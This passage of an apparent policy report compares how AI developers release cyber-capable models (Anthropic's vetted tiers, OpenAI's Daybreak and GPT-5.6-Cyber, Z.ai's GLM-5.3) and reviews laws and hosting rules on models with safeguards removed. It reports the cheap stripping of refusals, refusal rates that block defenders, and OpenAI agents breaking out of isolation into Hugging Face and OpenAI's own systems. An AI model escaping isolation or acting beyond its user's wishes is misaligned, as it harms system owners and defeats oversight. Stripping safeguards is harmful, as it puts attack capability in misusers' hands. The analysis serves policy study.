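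The department first made an exception to the order, authorising release to specific trusted partners. On 30 June it ended the order altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as legally unsettled whether a company has exported anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply.

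Because the models were closed, the government could act on a suspicion and reverse the decision 18 days later. Closed access also meant that every customer lost a tool without warning.

### OpenAI's separate model for defenders

By May 2026 OpenAI had a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which its filters blocked vetted defenders less often. On 10 August it announced a larger scheme with two tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's public model, without the outer cybersecurity filters. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to refuse less and to be better at finding and exploiting security flaws.

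OpenAI's reason for giving cyber defenders a less restricted model was that safeguards block legitimate defensive work and that defenders have little time before attackers use AI on a large scale. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates.

To measure the difference, OpenAI wrote a test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack.

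| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Switching off the filters raised the rate by only half a percentage point, because Sol's safety training made it refuse nearly all these requests even without them. So OpenAI had to change the model's weights, whereas Anthropic changes only the safeguards around the model for Fable and Mythos.

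The test is weak evidence about everyday defence because OpenAI chose requests that would show the difference between the versions. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders, including those who analyse malware or respond to break-ins. The completed requests also weren't necessarily completed well.

One of OpenAI's examples shows why it restricts the Red tier. The company asked each version for a program that bypasses a Mac's password protection to read a browser's cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A security tester might need such a program to show a client the danger, but it would also be useful to a thief.

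GPT-5.6-Cyber is not consistently more capable than Sol. It did better at building exploits on one test and at finding new flaws on another, but Sol did better on ExploitBench under the standard limits and wrote better reports of the flaws it found. OpenAI rated both "High" for hacking ability, which is below "Critical", the top level of its scale. OpenAI's decision to vet the users of GPT-5.6-Cyber but sell Sol to everybody is therefore based mostly on which requests each model refuses.

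OpenAI controls access to Daybreak through identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal declarations. From 1 September it also required individual users to have hardware security keys, which make a stolen password much less useful.

These measures do less to address another danger OpenAI acknowledges, that a model with fewer safeguards may take harmful actions its user never wanted. Checking a customer's identity can't prevent that. OpenAI therefore advises customers to run the models in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet. Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, although OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

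OpenAI has since used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, and two in Chrome that an attacker could have combined. This is good evidence that the model can help defenders. But OpenAI's own researchers did this work, so it doesn't show how much outside customers gain from the model refusing fewer requests.

### gpt-oss and OpenAI's wider policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss with open weights in August 2025, after the versions it had deliberately made dangerous stayed below its "High" capability level.

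OpenAI's later decisions fit the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber were both rated "High", but OpenAI sold Sol to the public with safeguards and offered Cyber only to vetted users. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI delayed a stronger model, Astra, which had reached "Critical" hacking ability in testing. OpenAI keeps more control over models that could do more without safeguards, which looks like a sensible rule.

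The rule depends on accurate ratings, though. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted in *The Defender’s Window* that the Hugging Face break-in showed the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. Such a mistake is harder to correct with open weights, but for gpt-oss it probably matters little now, because much stronger open-weight models are available.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

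Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Until then, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds.

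Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Most of these measures could work only on Z.ai's own service. The published weights do include the safety training, but Vonk (2026), describing Anthropic's study of the model in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200. That is hundreds of times what Volkov paid to alter a much smaller model in 2024, but still very little for a criminal gang. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the published model.

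The two-week delay was potentially more useful for fixing software than for protecting the model, but it was short. Most of the flaws in Z.ai's public ledger were still under embargo on 18 August, so maintainers had probably not fixed many of them when the weights came out.

Z.ai also announced the timetable before the assessments were complete, which suggests that it expected the results to affect the safeguards rather than the decision to publish. It was less cautious with GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model in the same family with 320 billion parameters. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Z.ai published that model's weights while the main model's weights were still due.

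Z.ai could not realistically take GLM-5.3 back now. Its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, shows 410,074 downloads in one month and lists 37 compressed versions.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 a month earlier was more like Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 than Z.ai's announcement might suggest. Moonshot offered the model on its own service from 16 July and scheduled the weights for release by 27 July, up to 11 days later. If Wagner is right, it gave no safety reason for the gap. UK AISI and CAISI tested the hosted model during this time and reported on 23 July that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot then had four days to act on this finding before its deadline. The case for delaying Kimi K3's weights was also weaker than for GLM-5.3, because Kimi K3 was much worse at building exploits.

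On 17 August, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, Brockman wrote that the open-weight model due at the end of the month "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it, as The Next Web noted in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

Brockman urged organisations to use AI to check their own systems, clear their backlog of known flaws and have tools ready for investigating break-ins. He did not call for a ban or ask Z.ai to wait. OpenAI sells products for all three tasks, though he says competitors' tools would also work. The advice is sound despite that commercial interest, since defenders have no control over what Z.ai publishes.

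### The releases side by side

| Version | Who can use it | Main safeguards | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 organisations | Choice of users | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.2 | Everyone | Safety training, strong filters, monitoring | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 and 5.2 | Vetted organisations | Vetting and monitoring, with some filters lifted | Yes |
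| GPT-5.6 Sol | Everyone | Safety training and filters | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Safety training, vetting, monitoring | Yes |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Approved defenders | Vetting and monitoring, with few refusals | Yes |
| gpt-oss | Everyone | Safety training, which users can remove | No |
| Kimi K3 | Everyone | Safety training, which rarely stops hacking | No |
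| GLM-5.3 | Security partners, then everyone | Safety training, which users can remove | Not since publication |

The companies keep the weights of every vetted version in the table private, so none of these cases tests the proposal by Özcan and colleagues to let credentialed researchers download a dangerous model. Downloading would give researchers more freedom, but the developer could not cut off a careless researcher's access.

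### What vetted access depends on

In the invented example, offering the unguarded version of a hosted model to everyone adds 54 to the harm. If the developer offers it only to vetted users, and vetting keeps out the people responsible for 98% of that added harm, the unguarded version adds only about 1.1, and a modest benefit to defenders would justify it. If vetting keeps out the people responsible for only half of the added harm, the version adds 27. The case for vetted access is therefore strong only while the developer can keep most misusers away from the model.

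A developer loses control over how a model is used if someone steals its weights. Fable and Mythos are one model with different filters around it, so a thief who copied Fable's weights would also have Mythos. A thief who copied Sol's weights would have a model that still refuses most advanced requests, at least until someone fine-tuned it, so the thief might look for GPT-5.6-Cyber instead. According to Brockman, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also penetrated OpenAI's own research infrastructure. He doesn't mention any stolen weights, but the incident raises doubts about the security on which OpenAI's vetting depends.

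Distillation achieves a similar result more slowly. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities. A dishonest vetted user would be especially well placed to try, because the restricted version answers questions that the public one doesn't.

Vetting gets harder as a programme grows. If each of 150 organisations had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, the annual chance of at least one leak would be 78%. At 0.1% each, it would be 14%. A leaked account is much less serious than leaked weights, because the developer can notice the misuse and close the account.

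OpenAI also lets companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into their own products and use them in work for customers. This spreads the benefit, but OpenAI then relies partly on those companies' judgement about whom to serve. Figures on rejected applicants and closed accounts would make it much easier to judge how well either developer's vetting works.

Vetting also loses most of its value once a comparable open-weight model appears. GLM-5.3, which builds exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, was published less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. This fits the general lag that UK AISI and Barry measured in cybersecurity. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI says that AI with advanced hacking skills will almost certainly become available worldwide, and calls the American lead temporary.

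By September, withholding Mythos Preview can't have prevented much exploit building, since an attacker could use GLM-5.3 instead. Restricting Mythos 5 made more sense because it was still well ahead of GLM-5.3. As open-weight models catch up, a developer that vets users should relax the restriction on its older models and apply it to its latest ones. Continuing to restrict the older models inconveniences legitimate users for almost no gain in safety.

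The benefit of a head start also depends on how quickly people fix flaws. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it, and by November maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Paying more people to write and check patches might help defenders more than another month of restricted access.

### Who gets through the vetting

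Z.ai has objected that vetting favours the powerful, arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them. The objection has some merit, because a large security company has lawyers, a compliance department and perhaps a contact at Anthropic, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have none of these.

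Vetting can also be too slow for an emergency like the break-in at Hugging Face. Brockman recommends applying for access in advance, which is good advice for organisations that know they will need it.

OpenAI has partly addressed the objection. It accepts applications to Daybreak from individuals as well as organisations, and has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for users such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Small organisations may also benefit indirectly when the security products they already buy include the models.

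Many small organisations may not need a version with reduced safeguards. Brockman asked the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. He thought many of the problems were harmless on their own. A simple website is an easy case, but a lot of small organisations have easy problems that nobody has yet fixed.

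These replies are decent but incomplete. A subsidy helps people who can't afford access, but not those who fail the checks because no institution will vouch for them. It also lasts only six months.

The low price of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the lack of an application form probably help small teams more than its public weights do. The model has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most small teams would have to pay someone to host it. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Mythos 5 at its launch. A company could offer a low price and skip the application form without publishing the weights. Z.ai's plan to audit selected open-source projects doesn't require public weights either.

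A small team that has a model's weights can be sure that no company or government can cut off its access. Before 12 June 2026, a security firm in Berlin or São Paulo that paid for an American model might have considered that risk remote.

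## Laws and platform rules for modified and harmful-purpose models

A developer's release decision doesn't bind people who later alter the published weights, so lawmakers and hosting sites have to decide which altered versions people may make and share. Most of their rules are meant to ban models made for misuse but allow general-purpose models, even ones that criminals could misuse. Lawmakers and sites can tell the two apart by what a model was designed for, how its maker advertises it, what it can do, or what its maker did to prevent misuse.

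### Four tests

The table shows which versions each test would normally single out for restriction.

| Version | Designed for harm? | Marketed for harm? | Dangerously capable? | Too few precautions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong general model with safety training | No | No | Yes | No |
| Copy with its refusals removed and a neutral name | Usually no | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same copy, advertised for cyberattacks | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
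| Small image model trained to undress people in photos | Yes | Only if its maker says so | No | Yes |

Marketing is the easiest of these criteria to prove but also the easiest to disguise, since an uploader can rename a file in seconds. Design is harder to disguise when the training data has only one plausible use, as with a model fine-tuned on pictures of one actress. Design is a poor criterion for uncensored language models, because removing refusals makes a model answer nearly all requests, harmless and harmful.

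Only a capability test covers a dangerous model with its safety training intact, but it treats that model the same as a copy with the training removed. It also misses small image models, which may be too weak to concern any government tester yet still be used to ruin someone's life. A test of precautions distinguishes the modified copy from the original, whatever the copy is called, but it is hard to decide how much credit to give a developer for precautions that other people can remove.

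### The EU ban on nudification systems

An amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent ("nudification" systems) or produce child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's original proposal didn't include it. The Council, which represents the member states, introduced it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

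The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that creates or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing the intimate parts or sexual activity of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The provider, roughly whoever puts the system on the market, breaks the ban in either of two situations:

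- Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

A deployer (anyone who uses the system for non-private purposes) breaks the ban only by using it to make such material. Using a poorly safeguarded image generator for lawful work remains legal.

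The AI Act defines intended purpose largely by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. On its own, the first condition would therefore depend mostly on how a seller describes the product, and a seller could try to avoid the ban by calling a nudifier a photo editor. The second condition makes that much harder because it also covers general image generators that lack working safeguards, such as cleaned training data, refusal training or filters. Someone who strips these from an image model and offers the result as a service risks breaking the ban even if the advertising never mentions nudity. For this one kind of harm, EU law treats a reduced-safeguard variant more strictly than the original.

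How the ban applies to open weights is less clear, partly because the regulation doesn't define "significant technical modification". If a court went by effort, removing refusals in a few minutes might not count as significant, and the original developer could be responsible for releasing a model that anyone can easily turn into a nudifier. If the court asked only whether somebody had changed the weights, responsibility would probably fall on the person who changed them. According to the regulation's explanatory notes, what a provider must do about reported misuse depends partly on how it released the system, with open-source releases given as an example. This suggests lawmakers did not expect developers of open-weight models to take steps that open release makes impossible.

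The ban on intimate material also applies to AI systems, and the AI Act doesn't regard a model as a system until someone adds components such as a user interface. A website that digitally undresses people is clearly a system, but a file of weights on a hosting site may not be one. The ban doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to an uncensored language model sold for writing malware.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000, which its owners might treat as a cost of doing business. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU when the ban took effect (NewsIreland.EU, 2026, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but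 apps still online*). The article appeared on the ban's second day, so it is too early to call this a failure of enforcement.

### The UK's two offences

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt anything "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the offence as applying throughout the UK. In July 2026, the official text still listed the section for England and Wales as prospective, meaning it was not yet in force.

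This offence depends on what the model was designed to do. Someone who fine-tunes an image model to produce abuse images would be guilty of adapting it, and someone who downloads the result would be guilty of possession unless they could prove that they had no cause to suspect what it was. The developer of the original general model would not be guilty merely because the model could be altered like this. The maker of an uncensored general image model would probably not be guilty either, unless there was evidence that they had altered it intending it to produce abuse images.

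A second offence, in force since 29 June 2026, covers tools for making fake intimate images. Under this section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, making, adapting or supplying such a tool carries up to three years in prison, but possessing one is not an offence. The test is whether "a reasonable person" would consider that the accused made or supplied the tool for that use, so a harmless name or a disclaimer may not help much. The accused has a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. Someone who had deliberately removed a model's safeguards would struggle to prove that. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on applying the law.

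For both offences, a "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Weights alone should therefore qualify, which avoids the EU's uncertainty about models and systems. A hosting company is exempt from both offences if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out.

Broad offences can criminalise well-intentioned work. The offence covering models for making child abuse images has defences for law enforcement, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom, and the government also planned a power to authorise outside testers. An unauthorised safety researcher who kept such a model to study it could be committing a crime.

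### When a modifier becomes a provider

For harms other than sexual images, the AI Act relies mostly on the duties of providers of general-purpose models, so it matters whether someone who removes a model's refusals becomes a provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

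Removing refusals takes far less computation than the threshold. The guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations, so the threshold for the smallest such model is a third of that number, about 3.3 × 10²² operations. Hadetskyi and colleagues used an average of 25 hours of GPU time per model in their experiment on 24 models. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/300 of the threshold.

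Computing power roughly indicates how much somebody has taught a model, but it is a poor measure of how much removing the model's refusals changes what people can get from it. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could argue that removing refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. It would then have to enforce duties designed for large AI companies, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, against hobbyists who may be anonymous and live outside the EU.

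The original developer still has duties, mostly concerning the model it released. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of open weights, and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. So if someone strips the safeguards from a text model, the original developer has probably already met its duties by the time of release, and the person who stripped them probably has no duties as a provider.

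### American proposals

The United States has no federal equivalent of the European prohibitions. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that sharing sexual images without consent was illegal and that some states also banned making them, but that the country had not explicitly banned distributing nudification tools.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave federal agencies until 1 August to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It also told them to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". That threshold depends on capability rather than method of distribution, so an open-weight model could qualify. But a voluntary review can't stop a developer from publishing weights, and it takes place before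 anyone else can alter them. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June was far more forceful, but it worked only because Anthropic could still switch its models off.

By early December, members of Congress had made three stronger proposals, none of which is law: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before an advanced model is released.

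These powers are much better suited to a company preparing a release than to a person altering weights that are already public. They would cover a copy with its safeguards removed only if the final law treated the copy as a new model or the person who made it as a developer. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that liability extended to copies that other people had altered, many companies would probably stop publishing weights, regardless of the bill's language on openness.

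### What Hugging Face removes

In practice, Hugging Face's rules matter more than any of these laws to most people who share altered models. According to Stokel-Walker, its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Because the rule depends on what a model was designed to do, as worded it permits a model whose maker has only removed its refusals.

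Hugging Face has not applied the policy consistently. When it removed the copy of GLM-5.3 labelled for offensive cyber use, it left up others also advertised for attacks. The makers of one said they had tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. If the policy covers any language model, it should cover that one. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

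Hugging Face's record on sexual images is similar, although its policy there is clearer, forbidding sexual content "created without explicit consent". Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that in 2025, after journalists sent the company links to offending models, it removed some but not all of them and did not ban the prolific uploaders. A year later, Transformer found many such tools still on the site, including ones targeting senior American politicians. Hugging Face may mostly react to complaints instead of searching for violations, but that doesn't explain why some models stayed up after it received links to them.

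Under the new UK offence, a response like the one in 2025 would be legally risky. Once journalists send a host a link, the host knows what it is storing and may lose its exemption if it leaves the file up. EU law is similar. The amended AI Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves host liability to the Digital Services Act, which protects a host that doesn't know about illegal content or acts quickly once it learns of it.

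Besides storing files, Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", free demonstrations that let anyone run a model in a web browser. In July 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* reported a near absence of safeguards on them. A model with a web page attached looks much more like an AI system than a bare file does, so the EU ban may affect the company most through Spaces. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the Commission said it was examining the findings.

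### Proposals for closing the gaps

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered openness, which would let only vetted users download the most dangerous models. The main decision would then come before release. At present, one company can publish, with hardly any testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and a shared standard could change that. Özcan and colleagues expect the scheme to take time and to need careful new design.

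The main objection to a restricted download tier is that it stops restricting access once somebody leaks the weights. The tier therefore makes most sense for a model that a few institutions need to modify themselves, and much less for one they could use just as well through a hosted service.

Governments could also require developers to test how easily people can remove a model's safeguards before publishing it. A company would have to report what resources the removal took and how capable the model was afterward. Companies can currently publish a model without knowing either. If the test were pass-or-fail, perhaps no current model would pass, since Hossain and colleagues found a successful attack on each of the 21 models they tested. Requiring a pass would then effectively ban open weights, including those of small models that could do little harm.

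It would be better to combine the two results. A model that remains fairly harmless without its safeguards should not have to pass the removal test. If the model is dangerous without them, the developer should have to show that they are difficult to remove, or keep the weights private. Even a good result on the removal test would need an expiry date, because somebody may soon find an easier way to remove the safeguards.

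A third group of proposals would impose duties on companies that host models stripped of safeguards. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that mass distribution is different. One objection to these proposals is that copies persist elsewhere, as 10a Labs found.

That objection is weaker for convenience than for availability. In the survey by 10a Labs, 43% of the applications built on uncensored models mentioned one registry in their documentation, and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. If that registry stopped offering such models, skilled users would soon find them elsewhere, but some casual users would not bother to look.

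Duties would probably achieve more if they applied to companies that run stripped models for customers as well as to those that store the files. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so most people who want a stripped version of one will have to rent access. A company that runs the model can restore some of the safeguards lost when the weights became public by checking customers, watching for misuse and closing accounts. 10a Labs has already found a business that commissioned an uncensored model and sold access to it.

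Such a company could move to a country without these rules, and a cautious company might turn away legitimate security researchers to avoid trouble. Lawmakers could make these refusals less likely by requiring monitoring and identity checks for the most capable stripped models instead of banning them. Companies could still move abroad, but criminals would have to trust an unregulated foreign company with a record of everything they asked.
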